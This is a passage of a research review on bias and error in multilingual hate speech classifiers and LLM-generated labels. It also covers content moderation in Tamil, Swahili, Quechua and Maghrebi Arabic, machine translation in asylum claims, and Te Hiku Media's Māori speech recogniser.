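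Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women shrank only slightly, to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, and both changes could be due to chance. The definition also made Hy4 worse for immigrants, whom it doesn't mention. Hy4's extra misses on sentences about them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its explanations mentioned that immigrants were not on the list. A team that writes its own definition for a prompt should therefore name every group it wants to protect.

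A simple comparison of false alarms overstates the bias. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 false alarms about Black people involved slurs that members of a group use among themselves, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On templates identical for all groups, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. Comparing error rates between languages or groups is risky because the sentences may not be equally hard.

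### When an LLM makes the training data

A small classifier trained on an LLM's labels learns the LLM's mistakes, including biased ones. If the LLM labels one in eleven hateful posts about women as harmless, the classifier will be trained on those posts as examples of harmless text.

The LLM's labels may also depend on who seems to have written the text. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 LLMs it tested labelled text in African American English differently from text in standard American English. When the only cue was the writer's name, ratings of how employable the writer seemed followed a different pattern. The paper suggests that developers may have trained models to avoid easily noticed bias, such as bias about names, but left bias about dialect largely untouched. Checking a small sample of labels against human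 ones is unlikely to reveal such a bias, because the errors are a small part of the total but fall on one group.

These tests cover American dialects. Low-resource languages such as Lombard also have varieties with different social standing, and the less prestigious ones probably have much less training text. Muhammad and colleagues give the example of *aboki*, which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. An LLM that had learned only the insult would mark friendly northern messages containing the word as abusive, and a classifier trained on its labels would do the same.

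*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared the labels of three LLMs on four tasks with those of people of different genders, races and levels of education, and found no clear bias towards any group's views. The probability that an LLM agreed with any one group was between 0.46 and 0.55. This is compatible with the dialect result, because the study measured whose opinions the labels resemble and did not test whether they change with the writer's dialect.

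In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) told 17 LLMs to label Bangla comments as an annotator with a particular identity, such as female or Muslim, and then changed the identity. Some models hardly ever changed their labels. Qwen 2.5 7B changed only 0.86 percent of its labels when the annotator went from "female" to "not female". GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31.45 percent when the annotator went from "journalist" to "not journalist".

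Hasan and colleagues call this annotator bias, but the prompt asks the model to adopt an identity, and human annotators with different identities also disagree about hate speech. A developer can avoid the problem by leaving the identity out. The study's accuracy results are more worrying for anyone who wants to use LLM labels. Several models had an F1 of only about 41 to 45 percent on six categories, although their explanations closely resembled those of human annotators by automatic measures. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a label is right. Larger models were not reliably better, though all 17 models date from early 2025 or before.

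Text labelled by LLMs helps small models most, and those are the models that low-resource projects can afford. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) used several LLMs to label web text in four languages, then trained other models on it. F1 rose by 10.6 percent for Llama 3.2 1B but only 0.6 percent for Qwen 2.5 14B. Very little of the text was labelled hateful, especially in low-resource languages, so a classifier trained on it might see few examples of hate in those languages.

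An LLM can write training examples for a classifier instead of labelling existing text. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) found that small models trained on a few dozen LLM-written examples could match or beat the accuracy of the LLM that wrote them, especially in low-resource languages. For hate speech, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, warns that generated examples reflect each model's safety limits and biases, including a tendency to avoid some kinds of harmful text. If an LLM writes insults about politicians but refuses to write misogynistic ones, a small classifier trained on its examples will learn to recognise only the insults about politicians.

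### Remedies and their cost

Labelling data in the target language is the most reliable way to reduce errors. Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, found in five languages that a small amount of labelled data gave strong results and that each further addition helped much less. Fine-tuning on English data first could replace some of these labels and save money, but the zero-shot experiments suggest that developers who do this should also test for bias carried over from the English data.

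Labelled data can be hard to get. Piot, Pichel Campos and Parapar (2025), in *Bridging Gaps in Hate Speech Detection*, found three suitable hate speech collections for European Portuguese and one for Galician, but could not obtain any of them, so they machine-translated ten Spanish collections instead. Models fine-tuned on translated data did better than prompted LLMs, though Piot and colleagues think data originally written in the two languages is necessary. Translated posts carry over the insults and targets of Spanish social media, so they will lack Galician insults that have no Spanish equivalent.

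Pooling labels from several languages can help when hateful examples are scarce, but it lowers performance in some languages. When Muhammad and colleagues trained one encoder on all 15 languages instead of one encoder per language, F1 for hate rose from 68.8 to 79.6 in Zulu but fell from 80.5 to 72.8 in Hausa. In Yoruba, which had only 150 hateful tweets among about 4,900, F1 rose from 6.9 to just 11.8, while GPT-4o scored 53.0 with 20 examples in the prompt.

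Local labels don't necessarily remove bias that comes from the encoder. In Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' Chinese and Spanish immigration tests, English labels caused most of the change in bias, so using local labels would probably help. In the German immigration test, a classifier with a multilingual encoder was more biased when trained on German labels than on English ones. Using a monolingual encoder worked better there, but not every language has one.

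Compression, which replaces each encoder with a smaller one trained to imitate it, was also tested as a remedy. It lowered F1 by about one point on average. It reduced racial bias in the zero-shot classifiers and gender bias in the monolingual ones, but increased gender bias in the zero-shot classifiers for German, Spanish and Chinese, so it does not reliably reduce bias.

Quantisation, another kind of compression, stores each parameter in fewer bits. Ibrahim and colleagues report that it hurt LLMs badly in the Ethiopian languages but hardly at all in English. This evidence is weak because their results list no model in both its full and quantised forms. It is still a reason to test a compressed model in the language where it will be used, since good English results might hide the damage.

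Another approach adds counterfactual sentences to the training data, so that a classifier sees the same label whichever group a sentence mentions. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested several ways of generating these sentences. All of them made the classifiers treat groups more equally on harmless sentences but less equally on toxic ones. On one set of templates, the new classifiers were as fair as the original for age but less fair for the other six categories, including nationality, gender and religion.

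Researchers have also tried to remove bias from the encoder itself. One common method finds the direction in the model's vectors that best separates, for example, sentences about men from sentences about women, and subtracts it:

new vector = v − (v · g) g

Gender bias can be reduced by subtracting the part of a sentence's vector v that lies along a gender direction g of length 1, which gives v − (v · g)g. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and g is (1, 0), the new vector is (0, 0.8), which has no component along g. A gender direction found in English may not match the one in another language. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025) therefore first maps the languages into a shared space, which made debiasing with English data work better in other languages. *Multiple-Debias* (2026) found that using several languages reduced gender bias more than using one.

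Both papers measure bias mainly with stereotype scores, not with a classifier's errors. The debiasing method can also overcorrect when a model's score is already close to neutral, adding bias in the opposite direction. This is a particular risk in low-resource languages, where a neutral score may only reflect weak language ability. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) gives this as the likely reason for its near-zero scores on Swahili and Yoruba items. In such a case, a developer would be trying to remove a bias that the test did not measure, and could make the classifier less accurate without making it fairer.

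## Evidence from deployment and from speakers

Unlike controlled tests, which use sentences that researchers chose, reports from deployment show what happens to the people who depend on these systems. Social media users, translators for asylum seekers and speakers of African languages describe frequent failures, while a Māori radio station has built a speech recogniser that gets about nine words in ten right. But few of these accounts include an error rate that an outsider could check.

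### Content moderation in four languages

The broadest study, *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), covers Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, who all worked for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries between April 2024 and March 2025. They also interviewed 69 people, including moderators and company staff, and held discussions with 39 language technology experts. The group sizes in the table are calculated from their published percentages.

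| Language | People surveyed | Had posts removed or restricted | Worried about removals | Worried about hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 147 | 58% | 78% | 82% |
| Quechua | 161 | 42% | 69% | 77% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 111 | 41% | 62% | 77% |
| Swahili | 143 | 22% | 50% | 76% |

The gap between Tamil and Swahili is too large to be chance, but the way the team found respondents could explain some of it. Local civil society groups distributed the survey, and people who have had posts removed may be more likely to answer a survey about moderation. Some removals may also have been justified. Swahili users often said they had broken the platform's rules, while about two-thirds of the Tamil users said the removals were an attempt to silence them.

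Platforms filter posts with keyword lists, classifiers and image matching. Elswah and colleagues found that companies now also use LLMs for Quechua, which surprised many of the language experts they interviewed. One company representative said the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Some moderators who did not know Tamil reviewed Tamil posts in English translation. Reviewing translated posts resembles the translate-then-classify method that Bell and colleagues tested, which helped least in languages with poor translation systems. The companies did not identify their models, so outsiders cannot look up how well those models handle Quechua.

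Some errors come from human moderators. Moderators reported reviewing 700 to 1,000 posts a day, or one every 29 to 41 seconds over an eight-hour day. Kenyans review most Swahili posts, including those from Tanzania, and a Tunisian may have to judge posts in Gulf Arabic. Quechua varieties differ greatly and have few fixed spelling rules, yet some large companies assume that a few speakers can cover them all. Moderators' decisions also become training data for the automated systems, so a classifier can learn their mistakes.

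Other failures come from the platforms' rules. Tamil users said platforms left caste-based harassment online because rules written in the United States don't list caste as a protected characteristic. A better model enforcing the same rules would also leave the harassment online. Wang and Song saw a similar effect when they gave an LLM a definition of hate speech that omitted immigrants.

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with three million users, relies mainly on human moderators and assigns them to content from their own country. Elswah and colleagues report high user satisfaction but no error rate, and they question whether the approach would work for a much larger platform.

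### Abuse in Quechua

Several Quechua speakers told Elswah and colleagues that they post in Quechua when they expect a platform to remove the same words in Spanish. This and the finding that 42 percent had posts removed can both be true, because many Quechua speakers also post in Spanish and the survey counted people, not posts in each language. Platforms may therefore remove too many of Quechua speakers' Spanish posts while missing abuse in Quechua.

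*Our Content Should Be Treated Differently* (Thakur, 2026) examined that abuse using the 161 Quechua survey responses, 15 interviews and comments on the videos of six women influencers. Of the 86 people who described content they had reported to a platform, 27.5 percent of the women mentioned sexual content or harassment, compared with 4.5 percent of the men. One creator said that platforms filter abusive words in Spanish and English but not in Quechua. A moderator said that the company had translated its rules from English into Spanish and then asked staff to adapt them to Quechua. The rules listed hateful words, but in Indigenous languages hate is usually expressed in a whole phrase.

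To measure abuse, Thakur fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual encoder, on English and Spanish posts and ran it on 28,625 comments. It flagged 15.3 percent as some form of gender-based abuse. But 30.5 percent of the comments were wholly or mostly in Quechua, on which Thakur considered the classifier unreliable. Counting only confident flags on Spanish and English comments lowered the figure to 5.9 percent.

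The larger figure was probably too high even apart from the Quechua comments. The classifier put 12.5 percent of all comments in one category, "misogynistic threats". In Thakur's validation test, that category had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.81, and the classifier wrongly flagged about 9.5 percent of the test comments that didn't belong in it. If the same error rates held for the influencers' comments, only about 4 percent would be threats, and roughly three in four flags would be false. Many of the flagged comments asked where the woman lived, which could come from a stalker or a fan.

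Thakur could collect only comments that were still online, so the data don't measure how much abuse the platforms had already removed. The analysis excluded the Quechua comments, so the evidence that abuse in Quechua stays online comes from interviews and a few examples. Thakur also had no classifier that worked in Quechua, which illustrates the practical problem for moderators.

### Machine translation in asylum claims

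Officials can reject an asylum claim if the applicant's written statement doesn't match their spoken account. *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, reports that this happened to a Pashto-speaking refugee in the United States after a translation tool allegedly changed "I" to "we" in her written statement. The database lists the tool's developer as unknown, so it isn't clear whether the tool was an LLM or an older translation system. The error would barely affect an automatic translation score such as chrF.

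The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023) describes other errors, including names translated as months of the year and wrong time frames. Its source is Ariel Koren, founder of Respond Crisis Translation, a network that has translated more than 13,000 asylum applications. In a version of the same story in the Taipei Times (2023), Koren says one of the network's translators estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40 percent of his Afghan cases. In another case, lawyers missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse because their translation app kept breaking down.

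The 40 percent figure is one person's estimate. The story doesn't include the number of cases it covers or how many of the problems affected a decision, and a group that helps people in crisis probably sees more bad translations than the average asylum office. Respond Crisis Translation also has an interest in the outcome. Its *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* criticizes the tools for taking translators' jobs and mentions at least one rejected claim. A Lowy Institute commentary on AI in asylum systems also uses the "I" and "we" case as its example, so there are fewer documented cases than the number of articles suggests.

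Errors may be more common than the few documented cases suggest. The applicant often can't read the English version and the official can't read the Pashto one, so neither is likely to notice a fluent mistake. Human interpreters make mistakes too, and none of these accounts compares the two. An immigration agency could compare them by having independent translators check a random sample of files and count the errors that change a fact, such as who was present or when something happened.

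### What speakers say about everyday tools

Azime and colleagues sent an online questionnaire to native speakers of African languages and local technologists in several countries. Most respondents said online material in their language was difficult to find, and only a few called finding it "somewhat easy". They mentioned Google Translate more than any other tool, but often questioned how well it works. Many were unsure whether their government had an AI strategy.

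The published results don't give the number of respondents or break the answers down by language. People who fill in an online form about AI are probably more comfortable with technology than most speakers, so the answers may understate the difficulty.

Azime and colleagues also sorted African languages by their readiness for inclusion in AI safety tests. They rated 15 languages, including Igbo, Yoruba and Somali, as "fully ready", 10 as "mostly ready" and 33 as "emerging". They put all the others in a category that needs basic support. The ranking uses the amount of web text, translation scores, speaker numbers and national AI policy. It doesn't use the questionnaire answers, so a "fully ready" rating doesn't mean that speakers are satisfied with the tools they have.

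One of their automatic tests comes closer to a user's experience. They prompted GPT-4o in many languages and checked whether it replied in the same language. It usually did in Swahili, but frequently did not in Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara, often replying in English instead. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

Evidence on whether chatbots help people who speak these languages is weaker still. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), for example, evaluates language tutors for African languages by having another LLM grade their answers. AfriqueQwen-14B averaged 40.5 and AfriqueGemma-12B 32.3. These scores can help a developer choose between models, but they don't show that anyone learned a language, and the grader may be weak in the language.

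A field trial would randomly give the tutor to some learners and not others, then test both groups. Detecting a modest benefit of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 learners in each group, and more if whole classes were assigned together. A project with a few dozen volunteers could show whether people like the tutor, but probably not whether it helps them learn.

### A Māori speech recogniser built by a radio station

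Te Hiku Media, a radio station in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five Māori tribes, has been recording Māori speakers since 1990. It built a speech recogniser to make its archive searchable and help revive the language. The station trained the first version on nearly 400 hours of labelled recordings, most of them from a community campaign. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that the training data later grew to about 5,000 hours, including English and synthetic speech, that the model's design changed, and that its word error rate fell from 27 to 10 percent.

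Te Hiku measured this on its own benchmark, Te Taumata, because its staff considered the Māori part of FLEURS too poor. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues compare the two:

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
|---|---|---|
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Material | Interviews, meetings, everyday conversation | Translated Wikipedia sentences, read aloud |

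The Māori part of FLEURS uses *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight, to describe heavy traffic, and two of its four speakers pronounce Māori poorly. As Te Hiku's model improved on the speech of native speakers born before 1930, its score on FLEURS got worse. Duncan and colleagues suggest this is because FLEURS contains no speech of that kind. Many of the speech results for other small languages, including some of Meta's for Omnilingual, also come from FLEURS, and few communities have checked its sentences this closely.

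Te Hiku also runs large companies' models on its benchmark, including OpenAI's Whisper large, which has about 13 times as many parameters as Te Hiku's model, and Meta's MMS, which has about 8 times as many. Te Hiku keeps the benchmark private, so nobody else can repeat the comparison, and a test taken from the station's archive favours a model trained on the same archive. The benchmark also over-represents men's voices and the Māori spoken in the far north. Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* gives the model's accuracy as 92 percent on Māori and 82 percent on speech that mixes Māori and English. Lee wrote the article for Nvidia, whose software Te Hiku used to build the model. If accuracy means the share of words without an error, the error rate on mixed speech is more than twice the rate on Māori.

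The speakers on the team have caught problems that the error rate did not show. One update stopped the model losing text when a second person started speaking, and the overall error rate fell. But native speakers in the region often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so that *whakarongo* ("to listen") sounds like *hakarongo*, and the updated model no longer always recognised this. It transcribed *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

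Te Hiku held back the model's release. Leoni and colleagues suspected that 930 extra hours of English, where an *h* sound is normally written *h*, had weakened the model's link between the sound and its Māori spelling. They added about 90 hours of recordings with more regional variation and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. The additions fixed the problem and lowered the error rate further. They had been willing to release a model that confused *ko* and *kua*, because either word gave a grammatical sentence.

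### Who owns the recordings

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. The Japan Times (2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours, about 0.2 percent, were in Māori, and that Indigenous technology experts objected to companies collecting such recordings without consent. Papa Reo, a Māori language project, asked who gave developers access to Indigenous recordings and the right to release models built from them (quoted in Willison, 2023).

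Te Hiku uses only recordings that people have agreed to share. Contributors keep ownership, according to the New Zealand magazine The Spinoff. The licence, named after *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. When the public broadcaster RNZ shared recordings for Māori language tools, it set its own terms and supplied only material that it had already broadcast. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) also rules out financial gain and any reuse beyond what the parties had agreed, and calls for a review of how well the tools handle dialects and old names.

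These terms protect the recordings, but they also prevent outsiders from checking the 10 percent error rate. Duncan and colleagues accept this and say that other groups working on Māori speech recognition contact them to share tools and benchmarks.

Te Hiku also had advantages that most language communities lack, including three decades of recordings, government funding and a team of about eleven working on a single language. Local involvement doesn't make up for a small model spread across many languages. *The African Languages Lab* (2025), a collaborative project, fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters for translation in 31 languages. Its model scored 72.3 in Swahili, close to Google's 75.8, but only 24.7 in Kinyarwanda against Google's 70.3.

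### Missing error rates

Companies could measure their own errors fairly cheaply. If one post in 100 in a language is hateful, a random sample of 10,000 posts would contain about 100 hateful ones, enough to estimate the share that the system misses to within about 10 percentage points. Native speakers could label the sample in about 83 hours at 30 seconds per post. The sample would have to include posts that the platform had already removed, which outsiders can't see.

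Companies rarely publish such figures, and moderators' contracts often forbid them from discussing their work. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) reports, from interviews with 22 AI experts working on the same four languages, that platforms also restrict researchers' access to data. Outsiders therefore mostly hear about cases that someone had a reason to report. For example, translators see the asylum files that went wrong, and Te Hiku's own staff wrote the detailed accounts of its success.

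The models also change faster than researchers can study them. Elswah and colleagues finished their survey in March 2025, and the asylum stories date from 2023. Newer models translate Swahili much better than those of a few years ago, so some of the reported errors may already be rare. Better models won't fix platform rules that omit caste, though, or the assignment of Tanzanian posts to reviewers from other countries.
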